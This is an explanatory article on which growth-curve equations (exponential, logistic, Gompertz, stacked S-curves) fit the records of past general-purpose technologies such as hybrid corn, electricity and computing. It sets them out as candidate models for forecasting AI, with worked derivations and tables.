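# Which growth curves fit past general-purpose technologies, and which fit AI

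## The curves and what they are fitted to

A growth curve is an equation that describes how a quantity changes over time. Technology forecasters take a record, such as the top speed of aircraft or the share of homes with a telephone, find the curve that fits it most closely and extend that curve into the future. Several equations can fit the same early data but give different forecasts, because some level off, some keep climbing and some turn down. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 such studies, on technologies from fighter jets to quantum computers, and counted 16 uses of S-shaped curves, which level off, and 9 of exponential curves, which keep climbing. People who forecast artificial intelligence now face the same choice of curve, and the obvious guide is the record of earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy.

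### What counts as a general-purpose technology

A 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularized the term "general-purpose technology" and gave such technologies three properties. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) restates them: the technology spreads to most sectors, it keeps improving and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. Most technologies do each of these things a little, so general-purpose technologies differ from others in degree.

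Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar developed the idea of a general-purpose technology at length in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*. Their later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, lists six identifying characteristics. A general-purpose technology works together with a cluster of technologies that support it, with others that it makes possible, and with some that go on to change society or politics. It has no close substitutes, it has a wide array of applications, and it starts out crude. They deliberately leave any effect on national productivity off the list. In their view, lasers qualify even though they fitted into existing structures and so never disrupted the economy.

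The same review gives a narrow and a broad definition of a general-purpose technology. Under the narrow one, the technology "has many uses across most of the economy"; under the broad one, it only has to be "widely used" there, even if it does a single job. The choice of definition determines how much of computing, energy, telecommunications and aviation belongs in the comparison.

Electricity passes either way, but Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found in 2004 that later patents cited electricity patents less often, and across a narrower range of industries, than you would expect for a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues reply that patents for washing machines or computers seldom mention electricity, which seems right. Computing also passes, but nobody can name the year it began to. The electronic computer was clearly not general-purpose in 1950 and clearly was by 1990.

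Nuclear, wind and solar power are harder to classify, but because they are ways of making electricity, they look more like members of electricity's supporting cluster than general-purpose technologies in their own right. In telecommunications, the strong candidate is the internet. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists it alongside electricity and semiconductors, but doesn't list the telephone. Bekar and colleagues suggest that in a world without electricity, semaphore and fast mail could replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the internet.

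Aviation is the most disputed case. Bekar and colleagues' broad definition includes the airplane, along with the railroad and the three-masted sailing ship. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, objected to this whole group. He argued that electric power and microprocessors are inputs into making many other goods, whereas a ship yields one final output, the movement of things from place to place, however many uses that output may have. His examples were ships and printing presses, but the argument also applies to aircraft. Jovanovic and Rousseau name steam, electricity, internal combustion and information technology as the usual members of the class, so their list includes the engine but not the airplane. But the encyclopedia entry *General purpose technology* reports that the economist Vernon Ruttan counted military and commercial aircraft among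 six general-purpose technologies that grew out of defense spending. If Mokyr is right, the aircraft record deserves less weight as a precedent for AI, but it is still worth keeping because it is a long and well-measured record of a major technology.

### Performance, adoption and investment

Forecasts often conflate three kinds of data. A performance series measures how well a technology works, an adoption series measures how widely people use it, and an investment series measures how much money goes into building it. Tsai and colleagues excluded adoption studies from their review because they wanted to project performance. Computing has all three kinds of data.

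A common measure of performance is the number of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, on a single chip. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives 2,308 in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years, along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Gordon Moore's original observation in 1965, according to Tsai and colleagues, was a doubling every year. The underlying dataset, described in Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023), takes the highest count in each year, so it tracks the best chip on sale rather than the typical one.

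Adoption looks different. Infoplease's *U.S. Households with Computers and Internet Use, 1984–2014* (2019) reports that 8.2% of American households owned a computer in 1984, 51% in 2000 and 78.9% in 2012. The American Community Survey's *Selected Social Characteristics* puts the share at 95.5% for 2020–2024. The definition of a computer changed over this period. *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (Martin, 2021) reports 92% for 2018 with smartphones and tablets included, but 78% for desktops and laptops alone. Two Census Bureau surveys gave 75% and 91% for 2017.

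Investment has a third shape. *Private fixed investment* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, records what American businesses spend on computers and related equipment. Spending climbed to $103.2 billion in 2000, fell 23% in two years, and did not regain its 2000 level until 2012. It then stayed near $100 billion until 2017, reached $178.7 billion in 2024, and jumped to $270.7 billion in 2025.

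Between 2000 and 2012, the transistor count rose about sixtyfold, assuming it kept to its average pace. Household ownership rose by about half, and business spending did not grow. A forecaster in 2012 could therefore have concluded that computing was growing quickly, slowly or not at all, depending on the measure.

The series diverge for several reasons. One is that spending is price times quantity, and computer prices were falling fast. DBnomics' *Computers and peripheral equipment* tracks the quantity that businesses bought, with price changes taken out. That quantity grew by more than 40% a year in the late 1990s. During the bust it kept growing, by 2.5% in 2001 and 5% in 2002, while dollar spending fell.

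Investment is also a flow, while adoption is a stock. If ownership follows an S-shaped curve, first-time purchases follow the slope of that curve. They peak when ownership is rising fastest, then decline even as ownership keeps growing. After that peak, only replacements and upgrades can keep total sales from falling.

Better performance does not reliably speed adoption. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that the price of computers relative to other consumer goods fell by a factor of 10,000 in about forty years, while that of electricity fell by a factor of 10 over most of a century. Yet households adopted the personal computer only about as fast as they had adopted electric service. The two economists call this puzzling and point to the effort of learning to use a computer. They also suggest that when prices fall so quickly, buyers save money by waiting.

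### Three equations and their growth rates

A curve family is a set of curves that share one equation and differ only in the values of its constants. The most useful way to compare families is by growth rate, which is the absolute growth dy/dt divided by the current level y. This equals the slope of ln y, the natural logarithm of y, so it is the curve's slope on a logarithmic chart.

The exponential curve is

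y = y₀ exp(gt)

where y is the quantity, t is time, y₀ is the value of y at time zero and g is a constant. The expression exp(x) means e raised to the power x, with e about 2.718. Taking logarithms gives ln y = ln y₀ + gt, whose slope is g at every moment. For the transistor series g is about 0.34 per year, or 41% a year with compounding. A curve whose growth rate itself rises over time is superexponential, and it bends upward even on a logarithmic chart.

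The logistic curve is

y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, the level that the curve approaches and never passes. The constant r sets the speed, and t₀ is the date at which y reaches half the ceiling. To find the growth rate, write E for exp(−r(t − t₀)). Then ln y = ln K − ln(1 + E), and its slope is rE/(1 + E). Since 1/(1 + E) is just y/K, the fraction E/(1 + E) is 1 − y/K, and the growth rate comes out as

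r(1 − y/K)

The logistic's proportional growth rate is r multiplied by the share of the ceiling still unfilled. Far below the ceiling, the logistic grows at almost exactly r, like an exponential.

The Gompertz curve is

y = K exp(−b exp(−ct))

K is again the ceiling and c sets the speed. The constant b fixes the starting point, since y equals K exp(−b) at time zero; a larger b only shifts the whole curve later. Taking logarithms gives ln y = ln K − b exp(−ct), with slope cb exp(−ct). But b exp(−ct) is ln K − ln y, so the growth rate is

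c ln(K/y)

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | g | 0.99r | 4.61c |
| 10% | g | 0.90r | 2.30c |
| 50% | g | 0.50r | 0.69c |
| 90% | g | 0.10r | 0.11c |

The exponential has no ceiling, so its column repeats g. Between 1% and 10% of the ceiling, the logistic loses about a tenth of its growth rate, while the Gompertz loses half. A Gompertz curve's proportional growth rate falls from the start. A long early stretch of steady growth therefore counts against a Gompertz curve, but it hardly helps distinguish a logistic from an exponential.

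The two S-shaped curves also differ in their inflection point, where absolute growth peaks. For the logistic, absolute growth is ry(1 − y/K), which is largest at half the ceiling. For the Gompertz, it is cy ln(K/y), which is largest at K/e, or about 37% of the ceiling. The difference matters most as the curves approach the ceiling. If both take ten years to go from 10% to 50% of the ceiling, the logistic needs another ten years to reach 90%, and the Gompertz nearly sixteen. Tsai and colleagues call the logistic and the Gompertz the two most common S-curves in technology forecasting. They also mention more flexible equations, such as the Weibull, in which the inflection point can move, but the forecaster then has to estimate one more number from the same data.

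### Stacked curves and overshoot

Two further shapes need more than one simple equation. Stacked S-curves arise when a technology goes through generations, each with its own ceiling. Suppose the first generation levels off at 10 units of performance, a second levels off at 100 a decade later, and a third at 1,000 a decade after that. Each generation saturates, but performance measured once a decade shows steady tenfold growth. The smooth line along the top of the S-curves is called the envelope. Improvements can also multiply. If three successive changes each make a machine ten times faster before their gains run out, the machine ends up a thousand times faster. In either case, growth lasts only as long as new generations or improvements keep arriving.

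Overshoot and collapse means growth past the level that conditions can support, followed by a fall. If a market can support spending of 100 a year, annual spending might run 40, 80, 140, 180, then 60, and settle near 100. Nothing in the first four figures indicates that a fall is coming. The dot-com years look like a mild case in the dollar series for computers, but not in the quantity series, which did not shrink in 2001 or 2002.

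### Measures that must level off

Some measures have a fixed ceiling. The share of households using a technology and the share of test questions answered correctly cannot exceed 100%. Once such a measure passes 50%, it can never double again, and its growth rate must fall toward zero whatever happens to the technology.

Household computer ownership in the US, for example, grew about 11% a year on average from 1984 to 2000, with little sign of slowing, by Infoplease's figures. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% would have lost nearly half its growth rate over that period. The spread of home internet access, from 18% of households in 1997 to 41.5% in 2000, probably kept growth up. At the same rate, ownership would have risen from 51% in 2000 to 100% by about 2006, but in 2007 it was 69.7%. Growth had to slow because ownership could not exceed 100%, so the slowdown alone was not evidence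 that computers had stopped improving.

Test scores behave in the same way. If a machine starts with 10% of answers right and its odds of being right (right answers divided by wrong ones) double every year, its yearly scores run 10, 18, 31, 47, 64, 78, 88 and 93%. These scores follow a logistic curve exactly, because on a logistic the odds y/(K − y) grow exponentially at the rate r. The yearly gain shrinks from a peak of 17 points to under 6, even though the odds keep doubling. A machine that had really stalled would also produce a flat line, so the score alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Plotting the odds helps, as does using a harder test or a unit with no upper limit.

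A series can flatten at a ceiling K well below 100%, because some households may never want the product and some test questions may have faulty answer keys. A pause is also easy to mistake for a ceiling. Jovanovic and Rousseau note that electric service had reached nearly 70% of American homes by 1929, stalled there, and began rising again a few years later.

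## The case for a single curve that levels off

The argument for saturation began with human populations. In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst set out to correct Thomas Malthus's assumption that an unchecked population grows at a constant rate. Verhulst reasoned that the growth rate should fall as the population rises, because each person has less land and food. If the rate falls in a straight line from r in an empty country to zero at the maximum population K, then at population y it equals r(1 − y/K), the growth rate of the logistic curve.

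Forecasters who expect technologies to level off treat customers, rather than land, as the limited resource. A refrigerator manufacturer can keep doubling output for a while, but each household that buys its first refrigerator leaves fewer first-time buyers.

### Hybrid corn

Economists took up the idea through *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), which examined the share of American corn acreage planted with hybrid seed, made by crossing inbred lines. In Iowa the share rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Griliches first tried to explain each year's change by changes in corn prices, seed prices and the hybrids' recent performance, but the trend was so strong that these variables explained nothing more. So he treated the yearly figures as points on a path toward a new stable level, and fitted a logistic curve to the data for each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts.

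He did part of this by eye. He plotted the shares on graph paper that turns a logistic into a straight line, and varied the ceiling K until the points lined up. Then he fitted the line

ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt

where P is the hybrid share, a fixes the date and b is the speed, the constant called r in the logistic equation. Each place came down to three numbers: a starting date (when the curve passed 10% of its ceiling), a speed and a ceiling. The last column below follows from the speed.

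| State | Start | Speed b | Ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| New York | 1939 | 0.36 | 95% | 12.2 |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

The South started late partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each climate, and seed companies went first to where they expected the most profit. The curves fit closely, with an r² (the share of variation a fitted line explains) of at least 0.89 in every state. Griliches advised caution about these figures because he had computed them on the transformed data and had dropped the points nearest zero and nearest the ceiling. He also made no special claim for the logistic, which he chose because it was simpler to fit than the cumulative normal curve. The two are almost identical over the usual range, and he called his curves a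 "summary device". The corn data are therefore good evidence for an S-shape but much weaker evidence for the logistic in particular. Griliches (1960) later reported similar patterns for corn pickers, hay balers and doctors' use of new drugs.

### Imitation among buyers

*Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) points out that the published corn study did not really explain why farmers didn't all switch at once, and gave no theoretical reason for using a logistic curve. Edwin Mansfield supplied a theoretical reason in 1961. According to *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2018), he was studying twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railroads, nearly all of which required heavy equipment.

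Mansfield treated knowledge of an innovation as a contagion. If a fraction P of firms have adopted the innovation and firms meet at random, the chance that a meeting brings together an adopter and a non-adopter is proportional to P(1 − P). If a fixed proportion of those meetings lead the non-adopter to adopt, then dP/dt = nP(1 − P), where n is a constant. The solution is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to learn from, and slow at the end because few non-adopters remain.

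The contagion can't start by itself, though. If P is zero, nobody has anyone to copy. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, dealt with this in 1969 by adding buyers who act on their own. His equation, which Van Brempt (2019), in *Forecasting modellen voor nieuwe producten*, sets out, is

df/dt = (p + qf)(1 − f)

Here f is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, and 1 − f is the share who have not. The first bracket is the rate at which those remaining buyers buy. Its constant part, p, is the coefficient of innovation, the rate at which people buy because of advertising or their own judgment, regardless of what others do. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much the rate rises as more people own the product.

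Van Brempt works through a case with p = 0.005 and q = 0.2. If time is in years, people who haven't yet bought do so at a rate of 0.5% a year at launch, entirely because of p. Once half the market has bought, the rate is 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 10.5% a year. New purchases peak after 18 years, when 48.75% of the market has bought, and then decline because too few buyers remain. The equation is a plain logistic with speed q when p is zero. If q is zero instead, the curve has no S shape, and first purchases are highest on the day of launch.

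Adoption can also follow an S-curve when buyers don't imitate each other. David preferred models in which buyers are fully informed but differ from one another. For example, a machine might pay for itself only on farms above a certain size, and that size falls as the machine gets cheaper. If most farms are medium-sized, a few large farms adopt the machine first, then the many medium-sized ones, then a few small ones. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) lists this explanation alongside contagion, herd behavior and the gradual acceptance of a new kind of product.

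Even for corn, economists dispute the cause. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936. He attributes early adoption to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose secretary had founded the leading hybrid seed company. He attributes later adoption to the droughts of 1934 and 1936, which one hybrid survived well. This variety of causes is reassuring for believers in saturation, because the curve's shape doesn't depend on any one of them. It also means that a close fit doesn't show forecasters which condition has to stay the same for the curve to continue. Griliches himself, in his introduction to *R&D and Productivity* (1998), wrote that he had not been "entirely happy" with a curve driven only by time.

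### One product replacing another

In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric left out the individual buyer. They looked at pairs of products that meet the same need, such as synthetic and natural fibers, and tracked the new product's share of the combined market. They assumed that this share grows at a proportional rate set by how much of the old product is left to replace. They also assumed that once the new product has a few percent of the market, it will go on to take all of it. The second assumption fixes the ceiling at 100% in advance, so the forecaster has to estimate only a speed and a date.

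If f is the new product's share, these assumptions make f a logistic curve, and the quantity

ln(f/(1 − f))

rises in a straight line over time. This is Griliches's transform with K set to 1. Take a replacement that goes from 10% to 90% in 20 years. At the start the transform is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.197. At the end it is ln(0.9/0.1), or +2.197. It has risen by 4.394 in 20 years, so the growth parameter r is 4.394/20, or about 0.22 per year.

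The whole history follows from that number. The ratio of new to old rises by about 25% a year and doubles roughly every three years and two months. The new product has 25% of the market in year 5, half in year 10 and 75% in year 15. Extending the line backward puts the 1% mark about eleven years before the 10% mark. The method's main attraction is that the ratio is already growing by the same 25% a year during this period of more than a decade, when the product still looks negligible.

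### Slower finishes and higher ceilings

The last people to adopt a product often have the least money, need or interest, so the last tenth of a market may well take longer to win than the first. A Gompertz curve allows for this, but a logistic is symmetric and gives both tenths the same time. Suppose a logistic and a Gompertz both go from 10% to 50% of a market in ten years. On the logistic, the rate at which the remaining holdouts adopt rises from 11% a year at the halfway point to 20% a year when 90% have adopted. On the Gompertz, it rises only from 8% to 11%. Holdouts meet more users as adoption spreads on either curve, but fewer of those meetings lead to adoption on the Gompertz.

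Competition can have the same effect. In *Modeling Use Diffusion*, Hamblin, Miller and Saxton start from imitation: each use of an invention is an example for others to copy, so total use to date, U, would grow exponentially if nothing interfered. But rival inventions multiply too, and people also copy those who desert to them. If desertion grows exponentially at a rate h and holds back use in proportion, then

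dU/dt = m exp(−ht) U

where m is the initial growth rate. The growth rate shrinks by a constant percentage each year, and the solution is a Gompertz curve.

The three sociologists tested this on 17 American series, including car production, airline travel, movie attendance and the number of horses and mules on farms. The Gompertz fit every series better than the logistic, with a median r² of 0.999 against 0.977. This result is less decisive than it looks because they fitted running totals, which rise smoothly and never fall, so most S-curves will fit them closely. Also, when a running total levels off, yearly use has dropped to zero. Hamblin and colleagues accept this and predict that every invention eventually becomes obsolete, rather than staying in steady use at a ceiling.

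The usual reason to fit a Gompertz curve to performance is that engineers make the easy improvements first, so growth slows as further gains get harder. Suppose a machine's speed initially grows at a rate of 0.40 per year, and that rate decays by 10% a year. The natural logarithm of the speed can then rise by only 0.40/0.10 = 4, so the machine ends up about 55 times as fast as it began.

The choice between a logistic and a Gompertz curve matters most when a forecaster has to infer the ceiling from growth that has only begun to slow. Suppose a quantity grows at 0.40 per year when it stands at 10 units and at 0.30 when it reaches 40. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls linearly with the level. It fell by 0.10 over 30 units, so it will fall by the remaining 0.30 over another 90, which puts the ceiling at 130. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate falls linearly with the logarithm of the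 level. It fell by 0.10 while the quantity quadrupled, so it will reach zero after three more quadruplings, which puts the ceiling at 2,560.

| Time after the quantity reaches 40 | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53 | 53 |
| 5 years | 103 | 141 |
| 10 years | 126 | 339 |
| Ceiling | 130 | 2,560 |

The two curves are indistinguishable a year ahead, but their ceilings differ by a factor of about twenty. Most of this problem disappears if the ceiling is known, as it is for a share of households that will clearly reach nearly 100%. The curves then differ only in how long the last part of the rise takes.

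The choice of ceiling mattered for hybrid corn. *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (Dixon, 1980) reanalyzed its adoption with later data. According to *Gini's coefficient of mean difference as a measure of adoption speed* (Jansen, 1992), adoption was complete by then, so Dixon could set every state's ceiling at 100%. Adoption in Louisiana must therefore have gone far past the 53% ceiling that Griliches had estimated. Nationally, hybrids covered 96.3% of corn acreage in 1960, by Sutch's figures.

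Dixon also found that the Gompertz fit most states better than the logistic. Jansen doubts the tests behind this finding. One needed at least 30 to 40 yearly observations, and Dixon probably had no more than 25. Another had little power to detect a bad fit. Jansen adds that the Gompertz performs poorly where adoption stops short of 100%. A simpler explanation for the low ceilings is that breeders kept improving the seed, so the ceilings may have risen after Griliches estimated them. Under either explanation, a forecast made in 1957 would have been wrong about Louisiana.

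### A general law of competition?

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, makes the boldest claim for the logistic. In his 1992 book *Predictions* and in later papers, he treats it as a law of natural growth under competition, which applies whenever something multiplies to fill a limited niche. Rabbits on a fenced range meet these conditions, and so, in his view, do products in a market. On this view, an exponential trend is the early part of a logistic whose ceiling is not yet visible. Some cases encourage this view. Hamblin and colleagues recount that the sociologist William Ogburn described the growth of American air travel from 1930 to 1944 with an exponential, and that Hornell Hart, who had later figures, argued that a logistic described it better.

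Competition does produce logistic curves, but in the new product's share of sales rather than in total sales. If sales of a new product grow at a rate of 0.30 per year and sales of the old one at 0.08, the logarithm of their ratio rises by 0.22 per year. The new product's share then exactly follows the 20-year replacement worked out above. Total sales never level off, and their growth rate rises toward 0.30. A constant gap between the two growth rates is enough to make the share logistic, so a logistic share doesn't imply a limit on the technology's use.

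The straight line also bends if the gap changes or a third rival arrives. In an essay on Mansfield's work, the economist J. S. Metcalfe makes a related distinction between a "logistic law", the mark of selection among rival innovations, and the logistic curve, which is only one instance of it. Tankwa (2026) goes further in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, arguing that S-curves are best treated as empirical regularities, not as causal mechanisms or universal laws.

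Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Emilie Rovito tested the logistic much more broadly in 2008, using a dataset of 115 technologies, from steamships to credit cards, that covers most of the world over two centuries. Most of its series measure how intensively people use a technology, in units such as electricity produced or cars per person. The economists fitted a separate logistic to each of 5,678 technology-country pairs. Comin and Mestieri report the results.

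In 1,291 cases the data covered only the late stages and had too little curvature to fit. In another 466 the technology was in decline because something better had replaced it, as happened to sailing ships. That left 3,921 fair tests, and the logistic failed in 53% of them. In 1,098 cases the ceiling kept growing, although the logistic assumes it is fixed. This happened with cars, trucks, televisions, personal computers and air freight, among others. In 454 cases the fitted speed was negative even though the technology was not obsolete; in Tanzania, for example, the population grew faster than the number of cars. In 202 cases the fitted curve began before anyone had invented the technology, and in 336 it began implausibly late.

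Some of these failures are weak evidence against saturation. The Tanzanian case, for example, has more to do with population than with cars. The rising ceilings are harder to dismiss, because they are the largest group and affect major technologies. Comin and Mestieri suggest a different curve for such series, in which the logarithm of use is the sum of a straight line and a term that flattens with time. The growth rate of use falls quickly at first but settles at a constant instead of zero. They applied a version that also accounts for national income to 25 technologies with good early data, and got plausible and precise estimates for 67% of the pairs. This version does better than the logistic, though on an easier set of cases.

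Defenders of the S-curve can reply that the test used the wrong quantity. Card transactions per person equal the share of people who hold a card multiplied by transactions per cardholder, and only the second has no obvious limit. Comin and Mestieri agree that S-curves fit the share of adopters well, and cite studies of hybrid corn, heart drugs, consumer durables and 22 processes in British manufacturing. This supports the S-curve for adoption but weakens the case for it as a general law. Any share has to level off, so the only test is whether its shape and timing are regular enough to predict.

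The defenders have strong new evidence on that point. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, assembled records of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves have very similar shapes. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which generalizes the logistic by adding a constant that moves the inflection point, forecast them best. Its forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when made at the point where a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level. But the study included only technologies that had already matured, so its result applies to growth that does level off. It doesn't show how often a technology that seems to be nearing its ceiling goes on to a higher one.

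## The case for stacked S-curves and for irregular steps

Many forecasters think that a ceiling usually applies to only one generation of a technology, and that a successor will rise past it. If they are right, a logistic curve fitted to today's devices may correctly predict the limits of those devices but badly underestimate how far the technology will improve.

### The envelope argument

Robert Ayres, a physicist who turned to forecasting, made this case in the 1960s and in his 1969 book *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning*. An expert on vacuum tubes may know how much better tubes can get, but computers don't have to use tubes. The envelope method therefore plots the best performance of any type of device that does the job and extends that line. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) cites his early defense of the method to support a broader argument that an economy changes direction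 slowly, so past trends are more likely to continue than to break.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the argument its best-known form in a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy over the twentieth century, through five "paradigms": electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each paradigm grew until its method reached its limits, and the next one then continued the growth. Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. Because the doubling time shrank, he was claiming growth faster than exponential.

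### A worked envelope

Suppose again that successive generations have ceilings of 10 units, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each follows a logistic curve and takes ten years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which makes r about 0.44 per year. The first wave reaches half its ceiling in year 10, the second in year 20, and the others follow at ten-year intervals. Total performance is

y(t) = Σ 10^i / (1 + exp(−r(t − 10i)))

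where i numbers the waves 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Σ means that their contributions add up.

In year 30 the first wave contributes 10, the second 99, the third 500 and the fourth, which has barely begun, 122. Later waves add another 17, for a total of 748. By year 40 each wave has reached the stage the previous wave was at in year 30, but is ten times as large, so the total is 7,491, almost exactly ten times higher. A tenfold rise is 3.32 doublings, so the doubling time is 10/3.32, or 3.01 years. The total wobbles slightly, staying within about 5% of a pure exponential from year 20 onward.

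The table below compares this schedule with three alternatives. In one, the fourth wave never comes but the rest arrive on time. In another, the fourth wave and all later ones come ten years late. In the last, no waves come after the third.

| Year | On schedule | Fourth wave missing | Fourth and later waves late | No waves after the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 748 | 626 | 611 | 609 |
| 35 | 2,170 | 1,170 | 1,030 | 1,010 |
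| 40 | 7,490 | 2,490 | 1,240 | 1,100 |
| 45 | 21,700 | 12,700 | 2,260 | 1,110 |
| 50 | 74,900 | 65,000 | 7,500 | 1,110 |

A single missing wave has little lasting effect. Performance falls to a third of its scheduled level in year 40, but the fifth wave is so much larger that it makes up most of the gap by year 50. A delay that pushes back every later wave has a larger lasting effect. Growth slows to under 4% a year between years 35 and 40, then returns to its old rate, but performance stays at a tenth of its scheduled level from then on.

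In year 35, the delayed series and the finished one differ by less than 2%. Few technology records are accurate enough to show a gap that small, so a forecaster at that date could not tell a ten-year pause from the end of growth.

The loss from a missing wave also depends on whether waves add or multiply. If each wave makes the same machine ten times faster, missing one leaves the machine permanently ten times slower than it would have been, even when all the others arrive on time. In some models of AI capability, S-curves multiply in this way.

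Equal waves at equal intervals give a constant growth rate, so they can't produce Kurzweil's curve, where the growth rate rises. If each wave brings a tenfold gain, a three-year doubling time requires a new wave every ten years, a two-year doubling time requires one every 6.6 years, and a one-year doubling time requires one every 3.3 years. So either the waves came three times as often by the end of the century, or they got bigger.

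New S-curves also don't necessarily start at the best time. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, worked out that the transition between two curves is smoothest when the new one is 3% complete as the old one reaches 90%. With that timing and the speed used above, the midpoints would be about 13 years apart, and performance would double roughly every four years instead of every three.

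### Splitting a record into waves

Perrin Meyer and Jesse Ausubel developed a way to work backward, from a record to the waves that might have produced it. Meyer (1994), in *Bi-logistic growth*, used two logistics for systems with two phases of growth, which may overlap or follow one another. Extended to any number of waves, the method became "loglet analysis", from "logistic" and "wavelet". Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, who use it to split the record of chip density into six waves, give the general equation:

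y(t) = Σ Kᵢ / (1 + exp(−rᵢ(t − tᵢ)))

Each wave has its own height Kᵢ, speed rᵢ and midpoint tᵢ, so a curve with two waves has six free parameters and one with six waves has eighteen.

The analyst first estimates the parameters roughly from where the record speeds up and flattens. A computer then adjusts them all together until the sum of the waves is as close as possible to the data. To check one wave, the analyst subtracts the other fitted waves from the record and divides the remainder by that wave's height. If F is the resulting fraction, ln(F/(1 − F)) should follow a straight line, as it does in Fisher and Pry's method.

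A related model keeps a single growing quantity but lets its ceiling move. In Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, new technologies raise the limit on a population, and the limit itself follows an S-curve:

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K(t))

They fitted this model to the populations of England and Japan, and each showed two pulses of growth with one change of limit between them. The model is probably closer to how many people imagine progress, since the same thing keeps growing while inventions raise its limit. With one change of limit, it needs six constants, as many as two separate logistics.

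With enough waves, an analyst can fit almost any rising series. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022), which fits growth equations with varying numbers of terms, warns that adding terms freely risks "chasing structures that may reflect noise". Its safeguard is an F-test, which asks whether the error shrinks by more than the extra parameters would achieve by luck. Burg and Ausubel use the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that charges for each parameter:

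AICc = 2k − 2 ln L + 2k(k + 1)/(N − k − 1)

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, N is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the data are under the fitted curve. A lower score is better. *Mono- and Polyauxic Growth Kinetics* (2025), a paper on biological growth in several phases, recommends trying one wave, then two, then three, and keeping the smallest number of waves that gives the lowest score.

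Suppose a forecaster has 40 yearly figures and wants to add a third wave to a two-wave fit. With three parameters per wave and one for the size of the scatter, the number of parameters, k, rises from 7 to 10, and the penalty for them rises from 17.5 to 27.6. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the third wave is worth adding only if it cuts the sum of squared errors by at least 22%. With only 20 figures, it has to cut the sum by 65%.

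That test is too lenient for most technology records, because their errors aren't independent. A series above its trend this year will often still be above it next year, and this slow drift looks like a small wave. Burg and Ausubel also use the bootstrap, refitting the curve to many artificial records made by resampling. If a wave's date or height varies widely between these fits, the data are not enough to estimate it precisely.

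Even a nearly perfect fit does not prove that the waves exist. In *Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function*, Rządkowski (2024) generated 202 points from one Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100,000, then reproduced them to within 525 using the sum of three logistics, one of them negative. He suggested that the three logistics could represent a product spreading in a good market, competitors holding it back, and a boost once their influence fades, although the data came from a formula that included no competitors.

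Penalties for extra parameters would have caught this if the analyst had also tried a plain Gompertz curve, which fits the same points exactly with three constants. But such penalties can only help rank the curves the analyst tries. Modis adds that a large S-curve can itself break down into a cascade of smaller ones, so the number of waves depends partly on how closely the analyst looks.

### Will the next wave come?

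Critics object that an envelope is drawn after the fact, from the generations that succeeded, and doesn't show whether another will follow. They also suspect selection bias, because a technology whose successor never came has no chain of S-curves to plot and so rarely appears as an example of an envelope.

This objection is serious but goes a little too far. Modis tells clients that a forecast already allows for any kind of event that happened repeatedly during the period it covers, such as rivals launching strong new products. By the same reasoning, a record with five successful handovers is some evidence that handovers happen in that field.

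Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how strongly past waves support a forecast of more. It initially treats all chances of success as equally likely, then updates on the record. After five successes out of five, it gives a 6/7 chance, or 86%, that the next wave arrives, but only a 6/11 chance, or 55%, that the next five all arrive. Selection bias makes even these figures too high. An envelope with five waves may therefore support a forecast of one more wave, but it only weakly supports a forecast of five more.

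Defenders reply that the old generation's slowdown pushes money toward its replacement, so successors don't arrive by luck. Richard Foster, whose 1986 book popularized the technology S-curve among managers, related performance to research effort instead of time. If that relation is logistic, an extra dollar spent when performance is at 90% of its ceiling buys 36% of the improvement it bought at the halfway point, and at 99% it buys 4%. A company that keeps its budget in the old technology gets less and less improvement for its money, while a less mature rival technology may offer much larger gains.

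This reply explains why one wave would follow another, which a line on a chart can't do. The reply works best when a plausible successor already exists and mainly lacks money. In *Choosing Technology*, Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) argue that the S-curve a start-up follows depends on how its founders choose between exploring a technology and exploiting what already works.

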